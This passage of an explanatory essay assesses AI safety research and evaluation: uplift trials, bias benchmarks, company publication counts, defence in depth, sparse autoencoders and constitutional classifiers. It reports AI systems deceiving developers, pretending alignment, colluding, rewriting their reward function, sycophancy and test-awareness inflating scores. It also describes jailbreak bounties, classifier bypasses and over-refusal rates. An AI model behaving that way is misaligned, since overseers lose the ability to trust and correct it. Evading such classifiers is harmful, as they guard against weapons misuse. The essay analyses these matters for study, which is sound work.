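The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either. Both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

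The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

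Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests overestimated how much the models would help because experts had written the questions. A novice, unlike an expert, may not know what to ask or be able to spot a bad answer. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, for example, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

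The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, and the trial didn't measure how much they could help a trained biologist. Companies don't run such trials for every release because they take too much time and equipment. This one took eight weeks in a specially equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

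### Which evaluations fit the claim?

BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In one question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong, though the text doesn't specify. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning can raise its accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

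In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Yet Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Companies less often report BBQ's separate bias score. They have therefore continued the practice despite contrary evidence and an available alternative, though nobody has shown that the bias score is much better. Companies may also base their decisions on private tests and publish BBQ accuracy out of habit.

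Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study could rise just because a model became more capable. But researchers also use tests of jailbreaks and over-refusal, which don't simply reward a more capable model. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, so a developer who reports both can't easily look good by making a model refuse more.

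Companies clearly rely on threshold tests, since their own policies require it, and a model's awareness that it is being tested can improve its results without making it safer. But developers and governments have responded by measuring this awareness and publishing much of what they find, and no one has shown that they passed over a better test they could have used in time. The biology tests are also evidence against the claim that companies choose tests mainly to make their models look safe. Those tests exaggerate danger and lead to expensive safeguards, so companies with that aim would have little reason to keep them, although an alarming result may also advertise how capable a model is.

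Companies' behavioural tests would also meet the third condition if better evidence showed that awareness explains most of the recent improvement in models' behaviour, but companies kept citing that improvement as reassurance.

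## What research goes neglected, and can visible progress do harm?

AI companies publish much more about techniques that also improve their products than about some of the dangers that worry safety researchers most, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. Some critics argue that progress on visible problems can do harm, because it encourages companies to release systems whose less obvious problems remain unsolved. This argument depends largely on whether visible problems delay releases, and there is little evidence that they do.

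### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on making AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published them between January 2022 and July 2024. The review assigns each paper to the one category that fits it best.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
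|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train on people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
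| Misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The lack of work on misaligned test models matters most for judging whether techniques work. To make such a model, researchers train a fairly simple model to have a fault, such as deceptiveness. They then check whether a safety technique removes the fault. Because they know the fault is there, they can catch a technique that only hides it. In one such experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

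Delaney and colleagues attribute the pattern to three incentives. Research can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential recruits, help it satisfy regulators, or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to say something offensive or illegal. Among human feedback methods, they expect companies to prefer RLHF to methods such as debate, which may need years of work before they produce benefits.

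Companies have several reasons to avoid building misaligned test models. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could give governments a reason to regulate. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown that its products could be dangerous. And because the test models are simple, a company learns little from them about improving its products.

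Companies can use good results on safety evaluations to claim that their systems are safe. Delaney and colleagues warn that this incentive might lead companies to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. They present this as a risk, not as something they found.

Interpretability fits the explanation less well. Customers hardly notice it and any benefit to products is indirect, yet it accounted for nearly a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote most of those, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. They left companies' values out of their analysis, so the three incentives can explain only part of the pattern.

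### A forecast about misaligned test models

Delaney and colleagues predicted from these incentives that misaligned test models would remain unattractive to AI companies, although they thought Anthropic might continue using them because its researchers had pioneered the approach.

Anthropic did continue this research, and in 2025 it published a replication of the test model from its "auditing game", in which investigators try to find a fault that colleagues have trained into a model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites this replication and a study by OpenAI researchers of models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The OpenAI study fits the forecast less well, because the forecast made an exception only for Anthropic. But two publications can't show how much this research has grown, which would take a new count of all three companies' papers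 under the 2024 rules.

The incentives may also have been weaker than Delaney and colleagues assumed. When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the study on LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the effect on regulation depends on what the research finds. If companies tried to build misaligned models and found it difficult, that would suggest alignment is easier than people feared, and governments would have less reason to regulate.

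### What the count missed

In a reply to the same post, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the study had missed about half of his team's output. Delaney answered that the missing papers had no matching keyword in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. He decided not to add them by hand, because that would have treated the three companies differently.

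Adding the three clear omissions Conmy listed would raise interpretability's share only from 24% to 27%. Omissions affect the smallest categories more, because one missed paper on misaligned test models would have doubled that category's total. Assigning each paper to only one category also affects their totals. Delaney and colleagues use the power-seeking category to discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they acknowledge that it overlaps with misaligned test models.

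The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading too. Google DeepMind has a team that studies how AI systems interact, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. The count excluded papers from this work for reasons such as having a first author who worked elsewhere.

Others may do the research that companies neglect. The UK government had committed £59 million to a programme on one kind of safety by design. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the control approach, said that counting papers wasn't a good strategy and that research outside the companies had probably done more for safety in total. Stein-Perlman also called the method crude, because it ignores the papers' quality.

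Even a perfect count of papers would be weak evidence of which techniques companies adopt. Companies use techniques they don't write about, and Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, because a published defence can help attackers. Companies also publish work on techniques that aren't ready for use. One prominent interpretability paper claimed only that its approach could plausibly make models safer. A technique may also attract many papers because it still needs repair, or just because new versions are easy to publish, as with DPO.

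Neglected research also doesn't by itself show that adopters kept an ineffective technique or passed over a better one, which is the third condition. A company can't pass over a technique that nobody has finished developing.

### Research on high-stakes uses

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger collection in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. It contained 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. For most of the analysis, they split the credit for each paper by where its authors worked, which left the equivalent of 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers.

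They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 67 corporate papers (4%) and 217 academic ones (6%) matched. The percentages are of all the papers on generative AI, not just the safety research.

The totals hide a difference between companies and universities. The table converts some of the counts into papers per 1,000.

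| Subject | Corporate | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 4 | 4 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. We would expect this if companies choose research for its usefulness, since made-up facts annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the numbers are small (24 corporate papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation), and a keyword search misses papers that use different words.

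Surprisingly, the collection also appears to leave out the final InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the collection combined. The collection isn't fully independent of the earlier count either, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their data from Delaney and colleagues. Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that the company may be holding research back from competitors.

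The two studies disagree about what companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues worry most about dangers from future systems, such as deception. Strauss and colleagues think companies already give too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harm from products in use, and they blame both commercial pressure and a preoccupation with human extinction. Both could be right, because if companies concentrate on how the model itself behaves, they may neglect both what happens when people use it and dangers that no current model shows. Companies don't neglect safety in general, at least compared with universities, since safety and reliability made up 16% of corporate papers and 12% of academic ones.

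### Techniques that fail together

Neglect would matter less if the popular techniques made up for one another's weaknesses. Many developers now layer several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing in different circumstances. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

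Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that some condition defeats every technique at once with probability c, and that otherwise each technique fails independently with probability q. Then for n techniques:

probability that all fail = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c is 2% and q is 8%, each technique alone fails about 10% of the time. Two techniques together fail 2.6% of the time, and ten together still fail 2.0%. The eight extra techniques add little because none of them works under the shared condition.

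Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and seven such conditions, which they call failure modes. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax. The other six are:

- AI abilities become extreme or improve very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
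- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The table separates the safety tax from the other failure modes.

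| Technique | Safety tax | Other failure modes, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Low | 5 |
| AI feedback | Low | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Low | 6 |
| Representation engineering | Low | 2 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
| Iterated amplification | High | 1 |
| Scientist AI | High | None clear, 2 uncertain |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. Dung and Mai explain that this is because all three rely on the usual way of training language models and on the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Techniques are also easy to adopt largely because they fit into the usual training process, so developers who choose techniques for ease of adoption will tend to end up with ones that fail together.

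A developer who compares techniques one at a time won't notice this. Suppose its current safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a technique that also fails 10% of the time, on exactly the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the safeguard, reduces the risk to 2%, even though it scores worse on its own.

However, representation engineering is cheap yet has only two of the six failure modes. In theory, combining it with debate would leave only one of them, dangerous behaviour in new situations. The expensive techniques may also look better than they are because they have had fewer chances to fail. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still a proposal.

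The counts are also judgements by two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. In their table, for example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The analysis is best read as a reason to test whether popular techniques fail together, since nobody can settle that by argument alone.

### Designing for a low safety tax

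Researchers know that performance losses discourage adoption, and some design their techniques to limit them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) write that techniques are "more likely to be implemented when they incur a low safety tax". This is their opinion, not a measurement of what companies do, but it matches what OpenAI's researchers wrote when they reduced the performance loss that RLHF caused in InstructGPT.

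Early in a model's training, Tice and colleagues add documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. Their technique requires extra text but no new algorithm. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions with no matching documents.

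The difference persisted after both models went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned answer 34% and 9% of the time. The models with extra documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

This technique was designed to have a low safety tax and still seems to work, so a low tax is not a sign of a weak technique. Anthropic has reported similar benefits from training on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. But the evidence has limits. Random guessing on a two-option question gives a rate of 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may be weak evidence of its tendencies. Choosing an answer in a quiz is also much easier than resisting a temptation during a long task.

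Tice and colleagues also found that the extra documents didn't stop models from becoming broadly harmful after narrow training. Dung and Mai list this failure mode for RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so this new, cheap technique shares a weakness with existing ones.

The experiment also revealed a gap in public research. The safety data that Tice and colleagues used for the later training came largely from public collections about toxic language and dangerous requests. It didn't target deception or power-seeking, and they call for public collections that do.

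### Wei Dai's argument

In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that solving some safety problems could make a catastrophe more likely. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or hard to grasp. The argument has three steps:

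1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a very powerful AI system while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Illegible problems don't delay deployment, so researchers have less time to solve them before it happens.

Suppose researchers are on course to solve the legible problems by 2040 and the illegible ones by 2045, and companies will deploy a powerful system as soon as no legible problem remains. The world then spends five years exposed to the illegible problems. If extra work solves the legible problems by 2035, the exposure lasts ten years. If researchers instead persuade leaders to take the illegible problems seriously, companies wait until 2045 and there is no exposure. Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is the most valuable work, and that solving legible ones has low or negative value for preventing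 human extinction.

Dai argues that a technique can do exactly what its inventors say and still increase the danger, because leaders treat solving one problem as permission to go ahead while others remain unsolved. This differs from the claim that developers adopt techniques because they look effective.

Dai also expects illegible problems to attract few researchers and little funding. By this reasoning, misaligned test models seem especially valuable because they can turn an obscure worry about deception into an experiment that a minister can follow. Delaney and colleagues cited possible new regulation as a reason for companies to avoid these models.

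Several readers asked for examples of illegible problems. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, includes weaknesses in iterated amplification and dangers from how humans and AI systems interact. Some of the problems are philosophical, and Dai cites a philosopher's impression that AI researchers have little interest in such work. A commenter on the list remarked that alignment work at AI companies will almost by definition concern legible problems.

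### Do visible problems delay deployment?

Dai's first step drew the most criticism. One reader of the original post noted that unsolved alignment problems are already visible, yet no leaders seem to be stopping AI development because of them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

The record of red-teaming and testing partly supports this objection. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led to a decision not to release a model, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. But many companies' policies now require safeguards before releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities, and before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed faults that outside experts had found. So visible problems sometimes lead to repairs before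 a release, but there is little sign that they cause long delays.

But if companies in the earlier example would deploy in 2035 regardless, solving the legible problems by then instead of by 2040 would spare the world five years of exposure to them. It would also leave just as much time to solve the illegible ones.

In reply to a similar objection, Dai said that the argument still applies to whichever problems actually hold up deployment. This preserves the argument but narrows its scope, because a researcher would have to know in advance which problems those are. It may also point to different work, since faults that embarrass a company or annoy its customers are more likely to delay a product than a danger that experts describe clearly but nobody has experienced.

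Another reader thought that leaders understood the alignment problem well enough but ignored it because the only sure solution, not building powerful AI, would require giving up too much. On this view, a less demanding solution would do more good than a clearer explanation of the problem.

Other readers doubted that obscure problems deserve more attention. One suggested that legibility may be a fairly good guide to importance, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. Another pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem often helps people understand it.

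A more general objection was that, by this reasoning, people should hold back from doing something good because others may respond badly. Dai answered that many people in AI safety already reason this way about research that makes AI more capable. The critic replied that such research is different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Dai pointed out that even a more capable system does harm only if someone deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it.

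### Are basic solutions a necessary first step?

Christiano had defended RLHF against a version of this argument in 2023. He saw RLHF as groundwork for debate and similar methods. He also thought that researchers in general could hardly make progress on harder problems without first solving basic ones.

In a footnote, Dai restates this reply as the claim that solving an obscure problem may sometimes require solving a more obvious one first. Dai would dispute the details of that dependency, and would also ask Christiano whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

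Later events partly support both of them. Researchers did use RLHF to study its own failures, as in the experiments on whether it teaches models to mislead raters. But RLHF was in a product with 100 million users long before debate or amplification was ready, which is the order of events Dai warned about.

The disagreement is also about when useful safety work happens. Christiano expects most of it to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because the most important failures will appear only in those systems. If so, the time gained by delaying early systems is worth fairly little. He also argued that holding back RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make later progress more sudden. The first argument is more convincing for problems that need experiments, such as detecting deception, than for the philosophical problems on Dai's list, which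 people can work on without a powerful model.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

One reader of Dai's post worried less about false confidence than about solutions that make obscure problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. An older criticism of RLHF combines the two concerns. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a rater, so behaviour that looks fine but is harmful can remain. Because the model then has fewer visible problems, its developers may stop looking for the cause.

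Christiano gave three replies in 2023. First, researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. Second, RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of the failures that matter, such as models that mislead the people supervising them. Third, avoiding RLHF wouldn't force anyone to find a deeper solution, because developers would cover up the same problems with cruder methods or adopt RLHF later.

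His first reply works better for developers than for anyone else. A company can compare its model before and after RLHF, but outsiders usually see only the finished product. Some outsiders, such as the cybersecurity agencies that Nguyen and colleagues criticised, do seem to trust the training too much.

The third reply is harder to dismiss. OpenAI kept its basic method even after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, an unusually visible failure that came partly from training on users' approval. If that didn't push a leading developer towards a fundamentally different technique, leaving the milder failures of untrained models visible probably wouldn't have either.

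## What happens when a favoured technique is shown to fall short?

Researchers sometimes give up a favoured technique after it fails a fair test, and companies sometimes pay for an expensive one that has survived severe testing. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days and later moved from refusals towards safe completions, but users could see the faults in both the update and the refusals. Techniques that users never see are a harder case because somebody has to look for their failures.

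### Splitting a model's activity into features

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features, which researchers hope to name, such as "French text" or "question".

Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations. The SAE chooses a strength for every feature and adds up the results:

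reconstruction = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

In one common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of features in use

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations with zero error either by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or by using only the third at strength 5. The penalty is λ for one feature and 2λ for two, so training pushes the SAE towards the single feature. Google DeepMind has trained much larger SAEs, with about 131,000 features.

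To name a feature, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly. They often have a language model suggest a description and test how well the description predicts the feature's activity in new text. The results make a striking demonstration, since anyone can type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which features activate.

Nobody knows what a model's true features are, so researchers could not directly check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found them. They compared SAEs by how accurately each rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of features, and by how well the descriptions of those features fitted. An SAE can improve on both measures without helping anyone make a model safer.

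In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues wrote in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that recent work had found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) effective at discovering interpretable features. They worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, where the team at one point described its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them.

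### A test against a simpler method

Several of the same people published the evidence against SAEs. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing SAEs on a practical task, spotting prompts from users who want something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the technique should already make something new possible.

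The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. It doesn't need named features. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. These included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected SAEs to do better on these prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

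The linear probe outperformed the detectors built on SAE features. The team measured how often each detector rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, and the probe scored more than 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training data. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between single features and the probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

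SAEs did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A detector could therefore have succeeded by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They acknowledge that this tilted the test slightly against SAEs.

The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. This test alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had found similar failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and planned to look at other subjects, including misaligned test models. They also advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between accuracy and number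 of features, one of the field's main measures of progress.

### What defenders answered

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment was weak evidence about SAEs themselves. Even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He thought the test showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help. In his view, SAEs were more likely to help when developers know that a model relies on the wrong cue but lack the labelled data to correct this through training.

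A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and on flaws in the SAEs themselves, such as missing features. The team member added that the few successes seemed niche or contrived, and that "if SAEs are awesome, it really should not be this hard" to find good uses. Marks accepted much of this, and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had to change their minds. He also pointed out that a simple text search turned out to do well in his own group's auditing game, where SAEs had first looked impressive.

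Other work has mostly supported the sceptics. Shortly before the DeepMind post, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at finding flaws in datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with. Because a real model's true features are unknown, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations, but an SAE that works should at least do well on data whose features are known.

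Up to 2025, SAEs were a fairly good example of a technique adopted because it looked as if it worked. Researchers relied on scores that could rise without any practical benefit, and linear probes were an older alternative that needed fewer resources. But a leading team then ran a test that could have embarrassed it, and acted on the result. This was easier than it would be with a safeguard in a product, because no customer depended on SAEs and no regulator had asked for them.

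The way the correction reached other researchers is less reassuring. Kantamneni and colleagues had noticed that researchers had published few negative results about SAEs. Smith and colleagues released their own negative results as an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. A team without DeepMind's reputation might have had less reason to write up such results.

### Screening requests and answers

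Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen what a user asks and what a chatbot answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used four steps:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
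2. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Other programs translated, reworded and disguised these examples to make the collection more varied.
4. The classifiers learned to tell the two sides apart.

One classifier reads the request. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and estimates after each piece of text whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

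Anthropic then paid people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten forbidden questions and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

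But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have used it in a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version. In automated tests on attacks unlike those in its training data, it reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

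The evidence of strong protection came from human testers' attacks on a version that refused too much. The version shown to be practical had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a later bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

The classifiers still blocked attacks much better than ordinary safety training. On a sample of the testers' prompts, safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads requests lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore had a more effective defence against skilled attackers than refusal training, and adopted it even though it was expensive.

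### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original system's computing requirements and refusals had limited its use. They first replaced the classifier for requests with one that reads each answer together with the request. This made the system harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by half. They then added a lightweight first stage, which passes only suspicious conversations to a more thorough classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't annoy the user.

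In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, the same simple method that had beaten SAEs. It reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. By the paper's figures for one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per piece of text, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the second stage.

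| System | Running cost, as a share of the original system's | Serious weaknesses found, and attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most impressive result. If the original added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a chatbot, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%.

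The improvement in protection is less certain. At the original system's rate, we would expect three to four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but even at that rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

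Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first paper to a new rate of 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the original design's refusal rate in the table above, which is 0.073%.

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, so a filter can block many legitimate biologists and still refuse a tiny share of requests overall. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

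Constitutional classifiers are nevertheless good evidence against the claim that developers adopt whatever looks safe. Anthropic paid outsiders to break them, published the weaknesses, and worked on reducing the cost instead of switching to a cheaper method. But it had a particular reason to do this, because its own policy required safeguards against these weapons. It also ran most of the tests itself, although British and American government testers attacked some versions.

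### A code of practice for safety papers

Wealthy companies backed both SAEs and constitutional classifiers and chose to test their own work. Most papers have no such backing. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check of its main claim. Four papers, all on red-teaming or robustness, reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of those on RLHF or interpretability did. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

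In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of practice with eight principles for any research that claims to advance alignment:

- Register hypotheses in advance and release the materials, except where they could help someone cause harm.
- Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding.
- Make no claim stronger than the evidence.
- Commission at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim.
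- Maintain datasets and models so that others can use them.
- Publish critics' attempts to break a result alongside it.
- Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
- Label speculation clearly.

Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Navaie intends the code to make safety claims easier for others to check, not to prove that a system is safe.

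The code would make it harder to publish a technique that only its inventors have tested, because the paper would lose marks. But the first team to follow the rules would face a hostile replication while its competitors published faster, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem that journals, funders and laboratories have to solve together. Teams would also start aiming for a high score. The proposal includes seven measures against gaming, but nobody has yet tested them under real competition.

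### Paying for careful work

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens extended the 2016 model of careless laboratories to find out which reforms might stop standards from falling. In the extended model, laboratories need grants to run studies, journals publish a share p of negative results, and reviewers catch a share r of wrong results before publication. As in the earlier model, the laboratories that publish most start new ones.

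The model's rules show how demanding these reforms are. When a hypothesis is false, a laboratory that wrongly confirms it publishes with probability 1 − r, while one that correctly rejects it publishes with probability p. On average, careful laboratories therefore publish more only if

p > 1 − r, or p + r > 1

If journals publish 30% of negative results and reviewers catch 30% of errors, a false confirmation has a 70% chance of publication and a correct rejection has a 30% chance, so careless work still has an advantage. Smaldino and colleagues found in their simulations that either reform alone has to be almost perfect to remove that advantage. Moderate reforms improved what journals published, but did much less to improve how laboratories worked.

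Funding had more effect. Standards collapsed when funders gave grants to the laboratories with the most publications, and collapsed more slowly when they awarded grants by lottery. Standards held when funders chose the most rigorous laboratories or ran a lottery that excluded the least rigorous. In many cases, even a lenient cutoff, which excluded only laboratories that wrongly confirmed at least 30% of false hypotheses, cut the share of false findings by about 60%.

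These results depend on some conditions. Very large grants let early luck outweigh rigour, so funders need help from better reviewing and journals that publish negative results. The model also assumes that careful work takes no longer than careless work, which makes reform look easier than it is. Funders must also be able to recognise rigour, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that people will game any automated assessment of it.

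A funder of alignment research could require each team to have outsiders attack its technique and to publish the result, then choose among the qualifying teams by lot instead of ranking every proposal. Funders would then no longer reward past publications, persuasive demonstrations, or results polished beyond the entry requirement.

### Assessors inside the companies

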